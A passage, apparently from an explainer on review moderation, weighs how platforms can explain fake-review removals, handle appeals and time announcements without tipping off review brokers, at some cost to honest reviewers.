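- **The general reason.** "We couldn't confirm that you bought this kettle" gives an honest customer something to correct. A list of the other accounts that made the review look suspicious would tell a broker which ones to stop using.
- **How to appeal to a person.** Google's record on Maps appeals suggests that a second look often changes the result.

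Fraudsters can also abuse the appeals process. A customer who was refunded in exchange for a review can still produce a receipt, and a broker can appeal against every removal to learn which appeals succeed. The platform could limit this by allowing each account only a few appeals or by asking for evidence that takes some effort to produce, but either measure would also make it harder for honest people to get their reviews back.

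A platform could also wait before announcing removals, so that fraudsters couldn't easily tell which change in their behaviour had exposed them. But if the reviews stay up in the meantime, sellers keep profiting from them. The platform could take a review down at once and delay only the explanation, but honest reviewers whose reviews were removed would then stay confused for longer.
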